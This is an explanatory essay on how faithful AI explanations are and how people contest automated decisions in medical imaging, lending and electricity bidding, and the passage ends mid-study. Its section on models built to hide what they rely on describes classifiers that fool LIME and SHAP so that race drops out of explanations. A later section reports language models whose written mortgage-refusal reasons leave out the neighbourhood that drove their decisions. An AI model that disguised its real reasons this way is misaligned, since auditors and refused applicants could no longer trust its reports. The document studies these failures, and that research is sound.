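A single pixel means little to a radiologist, so explanations of scans usually mark regions. Grad-CAM is a common way to do this. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) applies it to a network that reduces a chest X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels to a grid of 10 by 10 cells. Each cell holds 1,024 numbers for how strongly different visual patterns appear there. Grad-CAM weights each pattern by how much it affects the score for a finding such as pneumonia, then adds up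 the weighted numbers in each cell. It discards negative totals and stretches the grid back over the X-ray. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the map is coarse.

In this type of network, before the program discards the negative cell totals, all the totals add up to a fixed multiple of the score minus a constant. The map shows where the evidence for the score lies, but it can't serve as a second opinion because it uses the same evidence.

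Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a basic sanity check for heat maps. They replaced the numbers a network had learned with random ones and looked at whether the maps changed. Some methods produced maps that barely changed, so those maps can't have been showing what the network had learned. Chapagai and colleagues ran a similar check on Grad-CAM with two networks. After they randomised the last layer, the new maps had almost no correlation with the old ones (0.03 and −0.13), so Grad-CAM passed with both networks.

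They then tested whether the maps pointed to the right place. For 520 findings on X-rays from Stanford, the brightest point fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined 57.5% of the time for one network and 38.1% for the other. Other radiologists, asked to mark one representative point, placed it inside the area 88.8% of the time. Results varied widely by condition. At the hospital whose data trained the networks, the better network's map located an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time, but on X-rays from Vietnam it located thickening of the lung's lining only 5.3% of the time. A brightest point in the wrong place doesn't prove that the map is unfaithful, because the network may have relied on that place.

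Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a strange-looking map can warn a hospital that a score is wrong. They used 303,768 decisions per network, from the training hospital and two other sites. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive findings were false alarms. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and checked whether false alarms had less concentrated maps. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, this measure scored 0.484 at identifying the better network's false alarms at the training hospital. The network's confidence, meaning how far its score was above the cut-off, scored 0.646.

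The maps carried some information in Vietnam, but even there confidence was more useful. Keeping only the more confident half of the positive findings reduced false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced them to 50.3%. A warning system that combined confidence with the maps, tuned at the training hospital, never improved on confidence alone by more than about 0.01 at any site, and it did worse for one network in Vietnam. False alarms, like correct findings, usually came from evidence inside the chest, so their maps looked plausible. A map that highlights the lungs is therefore not a good reason to believe the finding, although another way of summarising the maps might work better.

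### Price forecasts and bids

The same methods can explain a forecast of an electricity price, but averaging over comparisons can hide an input's importance. Merrick and Taly explained a forecast of 210 bicycle rentals in a particular hour, a problem similar to predicting electricity demand. Using 100 randomly chosen comparison hours, the method attributed −10 rentals to the time of day, with a margin of error from −36 to 15. Using all the available comparisons, it attributed close to zero. Yet the time of day mattered more than any other input in over 60% of the individual comparisons. It raised the forecast relative to some hours and lowered it relative to others, so the effects cancelled out in the average.

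Horel and colleagues defined a measure for forecasting networks that read a sequence of past values. It shows how sensitive the output is to inputs from a given number of steps earlier. A trader could use it to see whether tonight's forecast depended mainly on the last five minutes or on yesterday evening.

Explaining a bid is harder, because the software turns the forecast into an action. The battery owner in the earlier example could sell for $90 or wait for a 20% chance of $400 and an 80% chance of $40, worth $112 on average. If a normal evening offers a 10% chance of $300 and a 90% chance of $40, waiting is normally worth $66. Shapley values divide the $46 difference into $31 for the greater chance of a high price and $15 for the higher price itself. But the greater chance alone would have raised the value of waiting to $92, above the $90 sale price, so the software would still have waited.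 The higher price alone would have raised it to only $76, and the software would have sold. Shapley values calculated for the decision to wait, rather than for its dollar value, therefore attribute it entirely to the greater chance.

An explanation of the forecast therefore doesn't explain the bid. Explaining the bid requires rerunning the whole system with altered inputs, including the battery's limits and the trader's instructions. Measures based on tiny changes are of little use because a small change in the forecast usually leaves the bid unchanged, so every input appears to have no influence until the forecast crosses the point where the action changes. A bidding policy that software has learned by trial and error has the same problem if it chooses from a fixed list of actions.

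### How often explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement. They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either used arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

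*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found the same thing in credit. SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of the ten most important inputs overall, but not on their order. LIME ranked owning a home first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. A lender that reports the top four reasons would include home ownership if it used LIME but not if it used SHAP.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, since they may measure different things, like the three rows of the table above. Explanations can also differ because the models do. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets and found that when models made identical predictions, their explanations attributed those predictions to different inputs in more than a third of cases. Both explanations may be faithful, because two models can compute the same score in different ways. *All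 Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) found that equally accurate models can differ even in how their inputs rank by importance, so a refused applicant needs the explanation of the model the lender actually used.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Researchers usually test an explanation by removing the inputs it names. If the explanation is faithful, the score should fall a lot. They can also keep only the named inputs, in which case the score should stay about the same. A third test checks whether the shares the explanation assigns to inputs correctly predict how the score moves when several inputs change. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that any two of these tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

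Suppose an applicant's file lists the same missed payment twice. Either entry alone raises the risk score by 30 points, and having both raises it no further. High debt adds 6 points, and every applicant starts at 4%, so this one scores 40%. One explanation of the score names the first missed-payment entry, and another names the debt. Keeping only the first entry gives a score of 34%, while keeping only the debt gives 10%, so the missed payment looks like the better explanation. But deleting the first entry leaves the score at 40%, because the duplicate is still there, while deleting the debt lowers it to 34%, which makes the debt look better.

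Shanklin and colleagues argue that the test for an explanation must depend on the explanation's purpose. They examined a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting the reasons given in refusal letters. The procedure ranks sets of reasons by their average Shapley share. They concluded that the purpose of the letters justifies some of the procedure's choices but does not settle others.

With images, the result also depends on what replaces the removed part. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested heat maps for a network that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed the most highlighted regions first and measured how quickly the network's confidence fell, with a lower figure meaning a more faithful map. When they painted regions black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347, hardly better than the 0.355 for removing regions in random order. When they made the network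 ignore the regions instead, Grad-CAM scored 0.336, much better than the 0.512 for random order. Black patches probably distort the network's output because its training scans had no holes in them. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports similar sensitivity to the choice of replacement.

Poolpol and colleagues studied only the MRI network, which was right just 57% of the time. Grad-CAM still came first or nearly first whichever replacement they used, so the tests have some value, though they are better at showing that a method beats random guessing than at choosing between two good methods. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which compared attribution methods on tables of data, found none that was best throughout, and recommends showing users how well the chosen method performs.

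### Models built to hide what they rely on

An organisation could also deliberately make these explanations misleading. LIME and many versions of SHAP work by having a model score invented cases, which often look unlike any real person. Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that first predict whether a case is real, then score real people by a feature such as race and invented cases by something harmless. LIME and SHAP mostly measured the harmless scoring, so their explanations could leave race out. Sarpong and Commey describe related attacks on heat maps, in which small manipulations produce almost any map while barely changing the prediction.

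These experiments show that deception is possible, though they don't show that any lender or hospital practises it. That possibility makes an organisation's own explanation weak evidence against an accusation of discrimination. An auditor can get better evidence by submitting pairs of realistic cases that differ in one respect and comparing the decisions.

### Reasons written by a language model

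A language model can give reasons for a decision it makes, but it produces them in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that they match what influenced the decision. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested the reasons that four small open models gave for refusing mortgages.

Researchers took 8,373 real mortgage applications from mostly Black, Hispanic or Asian neighbourhoods and presented each one twice to four models. The second version kept the same income, loan and debts, but its neighbourhood details came from a mostly white area of the same city with a similar relative income. The models had to approve or refuse each application and choose their reasons from the nine standard ones that US mortgage lenders report. Three of the four refused the minority-area version significantly more often. The largest gap was in New York,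 where one model refused 54.7% of applications with details from Hispanic areas and 34.0% of the same applications with details from white areas.

When changing only the neighbourhood changed the decision, the neighbourhood was the reason. It is not among the nine listed reasons, so the most accurate choice available to the models was "other". The list also includes credit history and employment history, but any explanation that gave either one referred to information the model had not received.

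Even when a model refused both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the minority-area version. This was also true of the one model that showed almost no gap in its decisions. Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood didn't reliably reduce the gap, and sometimes made it larger.

The models were small and had to pick from a fixed list, so the experiment can't show how faithful a larger model's longer explanation would be. But an auditor could test such an explanation the same way, by changing a fact, seeing whether the answer changes, and checking whether the written reasons mention that fact. Some lenders may prefer to have a language model put another model's Shapley shares into plain English. That explanation can't be more faithful than the shares, and the language model may add mistakes.

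### Models simple enough to read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong in some cases, which the user can't identify. *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) lists the types of model that researchers generally accept as readable: decision trees, lists or sets of rules, and linear models such as scorecards.

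Rudin's argument is strongest against substitutes such as LIME, which approximate the model. It is weaker against counterfactuals such as "Without the missed payment, the score would have been 16%", which can be exactly true even of an opaque model.

The two-mark lending model is readable because it consists of four numbers. An applicant who saw them would know that clearing the debt wouldn't be enough, and would learn more than from any set of shares. But people could still disagree about whether the debt or the missed payment was the main reason, because that depends on the comparison group. Reading a model makes clear what it does with the inputs, but doesn't settle which reason matters most or whether the inputs are correct.

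Readable models may still be less accurate than opaque ones, but in credit the evidence for a large gap is weak. Rudin's team entered a readable model in a 2018 contest run by the scoring firm FICO and reported that it was as accurate as the opaque models they tried. Horel and colleagues found that a smaller network with about ten of the 23 inputs made errors on 18.5% of customers, compared with 18.7% for the full network. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, the best combined model clearly beat neural networks once the cost of missed defaults was counted, but had no visible advantage over tree-based models. The last two results show that extra complexity may improve predictions little, but a smaller network or a model made of many trees is still hard to read.

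In medicine, whether a readable model can replace an opaque one depends on the data. Caruana and colleagues built a readable model for the pneumonia problem described earlier, and it was about as accurate as the opaque ones. Doctors could also see its misleading rule about asthma and remove it. That model used facts such as age and test results, but a rule about the brightness of one pixel in a scan would mean nothing to a doctor. Researchers have built networks that compare parts of a scan with examples from past patients, which makes some of their reasoning visible, but the network still determines what counts as similar. Before replacing the software from the Swedish mammography trial with a readable model, a hospital would need evidence that the new model found as many cancers.

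Even a simple type of model can be hard to read. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can follow a weighted sum with hundreds of inputs. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly readable models made people worse at noticing and correcting the models' mistakes.

A lender can train a readable model and an opaque one on the same records to measure how much accuracy the readable one loses for the lender's own applicants. It should compare the two models at the cut-off it will use.

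## What evidence would show that a decision was wrong?

An explanation can be faithful to the model even when the refusal was a mistake. In the two-mark example, an applicant who learns that the missed payment caused the refusal still has to find out whose payment it was before deciding whether to seek recourse or contest the refusal.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes further differences between recourse and contesting a decision. Recourse lets the applicant and the lender cooperate, because the applicant isn't questioning the lender's judgement. Contesting makes them opponents, and the lender may benefit from keeping its error hidden. Recourse also depends on things the applicant can change, such as debt, while contesting often depends on things they can't, such as race or age. One counterfactual explanation will therefore rarely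 serve both purposes.

Huang and Grote also distinguish two standards of proof. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision.

### What counts as a wrong decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, judge a decision by the decision-maker's own aims. A bank that wants to lend to people who will repay, and that has chosen how much risk to accept, can hardly object when an applicant holds it to both. They define three decisions about an applicant *i*, writing 1 for approval and 0 for refusal:

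- The normatively correct decision is d*(i) = y(i), where y(i) is 1 if the applicant would in fact repay.
- The epistemically correct decision is the one the applicant's true features warrant. It is d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ and 0 otherwise, where p(x) is the true probability of repayment for people with features *x* and τ is the cut-off.
- The actual decision is d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ and 0 otherwise. Here p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is what the file says about the applicant, and either may be wrong.

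These definitions use the probability of repayment, so a cut-off of 18% on default risk corresponds to a τ of 82%.

Refusing a loan to someone with a true default risk of 19% is justified by what the lender can know at the time, but 81 out of 100 such people would have repaid, so most of these refusals turn away someone who should have received the loan. The lender accepted such mistakes when it chose the cut-off, and nobody can tell at the time which applicants they affect.

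Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of contestability, and the top level gives the strongest grounds for reversing a decision. "Nearby" means within a chosen distance of the recorded features.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision doesn't match what the applicant would have done | Facts the model never considered |
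| Epistemic contestability | The decision doesn't match what the true features warrant | Errors in the file, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides some nearby case wrongly | A counterfactual or an Anchor that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is off for some nearby case | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

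If the file is correct, an epistemically wrong decision means there is an error "somewhere", and any wrong decision means the probability was inaccurate. But an error or an inaccurate probability doesn't necessarily make the decision wrong. Normative contestability is a separate matter, because a refusal can be epistemically correct and still normatively wrong.

### Why explanations rarely prove a mistake

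People often challenge a decision by saying that its explanation contradicts common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the common-sense rule is correct and ask what we can conclude from the contradiction for each of three kinds of explanation.

A counterfactual explanation can conflict with the rule that nearly identical applicants should get the same decision. In a set of German credit records, a model refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. If both requests deserve the same answer, one of the model's decisions was wrong, but it might be the approval rather than the refusal.

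The applicant could add that asking for more money shouldn't make anyone a better risk, so a lender willing to lend 1,382 has no reason to refuse 1,344. The lender could reply by withdrawing the larger offer, but it can't defend both decisions, which seems ample reason for a review. The model was also poor, as it was right 68% of the time on data where approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time.

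If a feature should push the score in one direction but LIME shows it pushing the other way, and LIME's weighted sum fits the model closely enough, then the model's probability is wrong for some nearby case. But a wrong probability doesn't always produce a wrong decision. Suppose a model's estimate of default risk rises from 30% to 32% as income goes up, when the true risk falls from 28% to 26%. With a cut-off of 18%, the lender is right to refuse in both cases.

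Anchors, a later method from the team that developed LIME, looks for a few conditions that almost guarantee the decision. For example, "this type of checking account and a loan longer than 31 months" is an anchor if the model refuses nearly every similar applicant who meets both conditions. The applicant may disagree with the refusal, believing that other facts in the file are enough for approval. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that this conflict, too, shows only that there is an error somewhere among similar cases.

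Their argument fails here. The proof assumes that the applicant's rule has no exceptions. If that is true and the applicant meets the rule's conditions, the refusal was wrong. The rule covers only values below 0.5, so it doesn't apply to the person in the counterexample, whose value is 0.55.

Their general conclusion mostly holds. The applicant in the Anchors case needs only the rule, the file and the refusal to prove the decision wrong, so the explanation adds nothing. Most rules of thumb in lending have exceptions, and the applicant may be one of them.

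A counterfactual can be enough by itself to show that a credit decision was wrong if it involves a feature the lender is forbidden to use. Huang and Grote argue that people can demand that a decision be reversed if the model would have approved them had they been white, with everything else the same. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical objections aside.

That counterfactual can be hard to find, because changing only race, or only sex, may leave the refusal in place when changing both would win approval. Five such features, with one alternative each, make 31 combinations to test. A lender that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can also pick harmless ones. Huang and Grote therefore suggest that applicants test their own alternatives on the model, with help from a case worker. The number of tests would have to be limited, because people with unlimited access could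 copy the model or infer other people's data.

### Errors in the file

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. The simplest is an error in the applicant's file. If the lender's model would have approved the applicant on the correct facts, the lender must either reverse the decision or reject its own model.

In the two-mark example, removing a stranger's missed payment would reverse the refusal, but correcting a wrongly recorded debt would not. Someone has to rerun the model to find out which errors affect the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues propose "what-if" access, which lets applicants see the model's output for a limited set of inputs they choose, and argue that European law may already entitle people to it.

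Applicants also need to see their records. In an example from Huang and Grote, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because of an error in her recorded debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the error only if it happened to mention that ratio. The bank could find the error more easily and reliably by asking Aisha to check her record.

### Facts the model never considered

A decision can also be wrong because the model has no input for an important fact. Suppose an applicant's file accurately shows a year without wages, but a letter from an employer confirms that the applicant now has a permanent job. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence. In symbols, evidence *e* is overruling if

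d_X(x) ≠ d_X,E(x, e),

meaning that the correct decision based on the model's inputs alone differs from the correct decision once the evidence is added.

The lender usually has no tested way to estimate how much a letter about a new job changes the probability of default. The applicant therefore has to argue that the job lowers the risk enough to justify approval, and the two sides may end up negotiating. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) proposes making special cases a distinct role for people who oversee automated consumer lending.

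Freiesleben and colleagues argue for considering extra evidence by proving that it never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions, provided the probabilities are correct. But the proof works only for a cut-off of 50%, where both kinds of error count equally. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose default risk is above 18%. It approves 100 people who each appear to have a 10% risk, and ten default. A new document would have shown that 50 of them were certain to repay and that the other 50 had a 20% risk. The lender would then have refused the second group, 40 of whom would have repaid, so wrong decisions would have risen from 10 to 40.

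The lender's profit would still have risen, from 40,000 to 45,000, if a repaid loan earns 900 and a default costs 4,100, the figures that give the 18% cut-off. Extra evidence therefore reduces the expected cost of mistakes to the lender, but it may not help applicants as a group. A refused applicant who chooses to submit a letter has little to lose, so there is still a strong case for accepting such evidence.

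### When equally good models disagree

Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as its random starting weights. Other choices would have produced models that are about equally accurate overall but give different predictions for individual cases. This is called predictive multiplicity.

Suppose five equally well supported models estimate an applicant's default risk at 14%, 16%, 19%, 21% and 23%. If the lender refuses anyone above 18%, the applicant would be refused under three of the models and approved under the other two. If the lender uses one of those three, the applicant can fairly object that an equally well supported model would have led to approval.

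Freiesleben and colleagues prove that disagreement puts a lower limit on the chance of error:

P(wrong decision) ≥ min{P(approve), P(refuse)}.

Three of the five models refuse this applicant and two approve, so either two or three of them are wrong, depending on which decision is correct. A lender that picks its model at random from a large pool with the same split therefore has at least a 40% chance of making the wrong decision.

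That 40% describes the random choice of a model, before anyone knows which one the lender will use, not the probability that this particular refusal was wrong. Once the lender has used a model that refuses, the decision is correct if the true risk is above 18% and wrong if it is below, and the split between the models doesn't show which is the case. The average of the five scores, 18.6%, is weak evidence for refusal.

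Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that multiplicity can make a decision indefensible by the lender's own standards. That seems too strong for a split of three to two. The applicant has shown that the evidence didn't require a refusal. That should trigger a review, but it doesn't prove the refusal was mistaken.

In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) call the minority's share of the models the conflict ratio. It is 40% in this example, out of a maximum of 50%. They recommend that organisations keep a set of alternative models, calculate the ratio for each person, and have people examine cases where it is high. A few hundred models may be enough if each is trained on a different sample of the data. In their test on artificial data, 200 such models revealed more of the disagreement than 10,000 models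 trained on identical records.

There is little good evidence on how many borrowers or patients are affected by disagreement between models. Frohnapfel and colleagues found that about 500 decision trees disagreed about 48% of people in records used to predict whether US defendants will reoffend. A search of more than two million trees raised the figure to 52%. Those rates count a person as affected even if only one tree gives a different prediction, and they include trees that performed somewhat worse than the best one. Frohnapfel and colleagues also tested credit and breast cancer data, but published those results as curves without stating the rates. They had also balanced the credit-card data so that half the customers defaulted, a far higher share than a lender would normally see.

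*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) argues that multiplicity can be far milder than worst-case analysis suggests, because many different models make the same predictions. But agreement among models doesn't guarantee that a prediction is reliable. *Robust Ambiguity Detection (RAD) From Model- and Feature-Space Consistency* (2026) points out that models that agree about one applicant may give the opposite result for a nearly identical one.

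### What a lender should do about disagreement

A lender may correctly object that it has to set a cutoff somewhere, and that any way of choosing between equally good models is a tie-break. Combining the models doesn't avoid the problem. The average of the five scores is 18.6%, so the lender would refuse, but without the model that gave 23%, the average would be 17.5% and the lender would approve.

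Users can reduce some disagreements between models before they need a tie-break. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) tests a procedure that finds groups of people for whom two models' predictions differ, compares the predictions with those people's actual outcomes, and corrects the model that was less accurate for that group. The corrected models disagreed less. A lender can do this only for people whose outcomes it knows, which excludes most of the applicants it refused.

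If different models give the same person scores between 14% and 23%, the scores suggest a close call that more information may not settle. If two models give scores of 3% and 60%, the training data probably contained few similar people, and the lender should ask for more documents. Naveena Karusala, a researcher quoted by Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), similarly proposes that when a background check leaves a housing applicant on the boundary, the system should request more information or pass the case to a human reviewer.

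Human review won't help if the reviewer simply follows the score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a test for this that was used in college admissions. Researchers randomly show each reviewer scores from one of two equally accurate models, then check whether the decisions follow the scores. A lender could run the same test on its loan officers. *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* warns that heavy workloads can turn review into a formality, but its reviewers were language models in a simulation, so it is weak evidence about people.

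If the tie remains, the lender could resolve it in the applicant's favour, as *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* suggests for people facing risk assessments. With the profits and losses above, approving an applicant at 18.6% would cost the lender only about 30 on average. The rule should require approval from a substantial minority of models, because a single approval among thousands is weak evidence. The lender must also draw the models at random before looking at the applicant, since anyone who searches long enough can probably find a model that gives the answer they want.

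A lender that sets such a rule in advance and applies it to everyone can defend its decisions as consistent, but it shouldn't tell the applicant in the example that the evidence required a refusal.

### Diagnosis and bidding

All three kinds of evidence also apply to diagnosis, although they will more often justify another test than reversing the decision. A hospital may have scored the wrong patient's scan. Equally good networks may disagree about a mammogram, which is a reason for a second radiologist to read it. A doctor may also know something that wasn't in the software's input, such as that the patient has found a lump.

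In an example from Huang and Grote, a model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. The prediction makes sense for many vegans, because their diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the usual pattern probably doesn't apply. Yaojun would need to know a fair amount of medicine to make this argument.

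Errors in the inputs carry over most easily to electricity bidding. For example, the software might use an outdated figure for the battery's charge or miss a notice that a power line has failed.

Forecasting models can disagree too. In the earlier battery example, the owner waited because the forecast gave a 20% chance of a high price. If an equally good model put the chance at 10%, waiting would be worth only $76, so the owner should sell at once for $90. A regulator could then ask whether the owner chose the first forecast because it justified holding back power.

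However, Freiesleben and colleagues' framework doesn't cover the main complaint rivals and households may have. Its standard is the decision-maker's own aims, and a bid that pushes up the price may serve the owner's aims perfectly. To call that bid wrong, a critic needs a rule about how companies may behave in the market.

### Whether people can use the evidence

A person with good evidence that a decision was wrong still needs a way to present it and someone with the power to act on it. Moreira and colleagues introduced the Contestability Assessment Scale in 2025 to measure these conditions as well as the quality of explanations. It rates a system on eight properties and combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 1. Explainability counts for 30% of the score. Openness to challenges, traceability and safeguards count for 12% each, and adaptivity and auditing for 10% each. Ease of contesting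 and the quality of explanations, as rated by users, count for 7% each.

Moreira and colleagues applied the scale to three unnamed systems. A radiology system scored 0.551, higher than a bank's credit-scoring system, even though patients had no way to appeal and the bank's applicants could appeal online for free. The bank system's published total is 0.44, but its components add up to 0.513.

The ranking is odd for a measure of contestability, partly because of the weights. Free appeals, clear deadlines and a route to a higher reviewer all fall under ease of contesting, so together they can add only 0.021 to the score, while a fully readable model adds 0.30 even if nobody can appeal. Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and allow users to change the weights. They didn't test whether organisations with higher scores correct more of their mistakes, so the scale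 is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement.

In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counselors, who help people challenge decisions, to design an interface for understanding and contesting the results of a welfare fraud detection system. They first studied what information the counselors needed, then designed and evaluated rough and more polished versions of the interface.

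The counselors prioritized information about the procedure and tools for exploring the model's predictions. They wanted short, simple explanations that considered how the information might affect clients emotionally. Explanations helped them find possible grounds for a challenge and talk to clients, but human intervention remained crucial. The findings don't show whether an interface that met these needs would lead agencies to reverse more wrong decisions.

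## Do explanations help clinicians catch a wrong score?

A clinician who receives a score can accept it, order another test or override it. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) examined this choice among general practitioners and emergency doctors, using chest X-rays that might show a collapsed lung. For each X-ray, the doctors answered yes, no, or that they weren't sure and would order a CT scan. They then saw the software's marks on the same X-ray and said whether they would order the scan. Another test can settle a doctor's doubts about the software, but it costs money and takes time, and a CT scan also exposes the patient to radiation.

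Over-reliance means following a model when it is less accurate than the clinician's own judgement, and under-reliance means not following it when it is more accurate. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) applies these definitions to each case by comparing the clinician's estimate and the model's with the truth. Clinicians don't know the truth when they decide, so they need some other sign that a score is wrong. An explanation could provide one, but if it only makes clinicians more willing to follow every score, it will reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance.

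Average accuracy can hide a failure to catch wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with AI advice based on several kinds of data, written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At those rates, explanations would raise overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about a third of the time, even though they showed no sign of helping people catch mistakes. Researchers therefore need to report results separately for cases where the model was wrong.

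Over-reliance can be severe even among specialists. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the experiment can't show how often wrong suggestions mislead radiologists in a clinic.

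### A trial with deliberately biased models

A 2023 randomised trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

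The researchers asked each clinician to assess two cases alone and six with a model's scores. For three of the six, they used models they had deliberately trained to be biased. One of these gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-rays. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps for biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of patients over 80.

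Without a model, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Scores from the normal model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when they also saw heat maps. Scores from the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with heat maps. The heat maps therefore seemed to reduce the loss by about 2 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without a model.

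This should have been a relatively easy test for heat maps because the fault was visible. A model that uses bones to diagnose pneumonia is plainly relying on the wrong evidence, whereas the technical tests described earlier found that false alarms on chest X-rays usually come from evidence inside the chest. Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A bright patch over the spine doesn't show a busy doctor that the model has estimated the patient's age.

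### Heat maps and similar past cases

Later studies have mostly confirmed that heat maps do little to improve decisions. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of these, 37 used heat maps or other feature attributions, which clinicians often rated as understandable and trustworthy. But 21 of the 51 studies only checked the explanations or surveyed opinions of them, without measuring whether they changed a diagnosis.

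In one of the stronger experiments in the review, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans in three stages. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a heat map. The last increase could have been due to chance, and 31% of the changes that the explanations prompted were wrong. In another study, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer became less accurate as the software gave them more detail about its confidence and the tumour's location.

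Ud Din and colleagues also describe a larger experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Neither heat maps alone nor heat maps with numerical details reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers designed the explanations by hand, so real software might have produced different ones.

Only four of the 51 studies tested explanations with real or near-real patients as part of clinical work. In one, 45 emergency doctors saw Grad-CAM heat maps while interpreting routine chest X-rays for COVID-19, and their diagnoses didn't change. In another, at three medical centres, diagnosis improved significantly.

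Ud Din and colleagues consider similar past cases and counterfactual explanations more promising, because they make clinicians compare alternatives instead of only looking at a highlighted area. In a study with 16 readers, showing similar cases improved accuracy without making the readers complacent. In another, ten clinicians did better with evidence for and against a diagnosis than with a single prediction. Both studies were small. The strongest evidence in the review is an experiment with 118 participants, in which counterfactuals produced more trust and satisfaction than heat maps did, but more trust is harmful if the score is wrong.

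Nicolson and colleagues tested similar cases as explanations with nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician, who estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Each participant assessed 65 images in each of three stages. Working alone, they were wrong by 23.5 days on average. Seeing the model's estimate reduced their average error to 15.7 days. In the third stage, they also saw parts of past images that the model had identified as similar. Their average error was then 14.3 days, but the further improvement was not significant.

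The model alone was wrong by only 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better to copy it. Under-reliance was more than twice as common as over-reliance in the third stage. Some participants became less accurate once they saw the explanations, and nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand predicted who would benefit. However, participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped had generally improved.

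Prinster and colleagues' experiment on chest X-rays found almost the opposite of what Ud Din and colleagues' work would suggest. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the image than with explanations based on typical examples. Similar cases may help only if they resemble the patient in a way that matters for the diagnosis, but no study has yet established this.

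### Written reasons and cited sources

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared four forms of evidence by randomly assigning people to see a model's prediction and confidence alone, or with a heat map, similar images, or reasons written by a language model. In the first part, 623 people without medical training tried to tell melanoma from harmless moles. Each judged 12 images, and the model classified 10 of them correctly.

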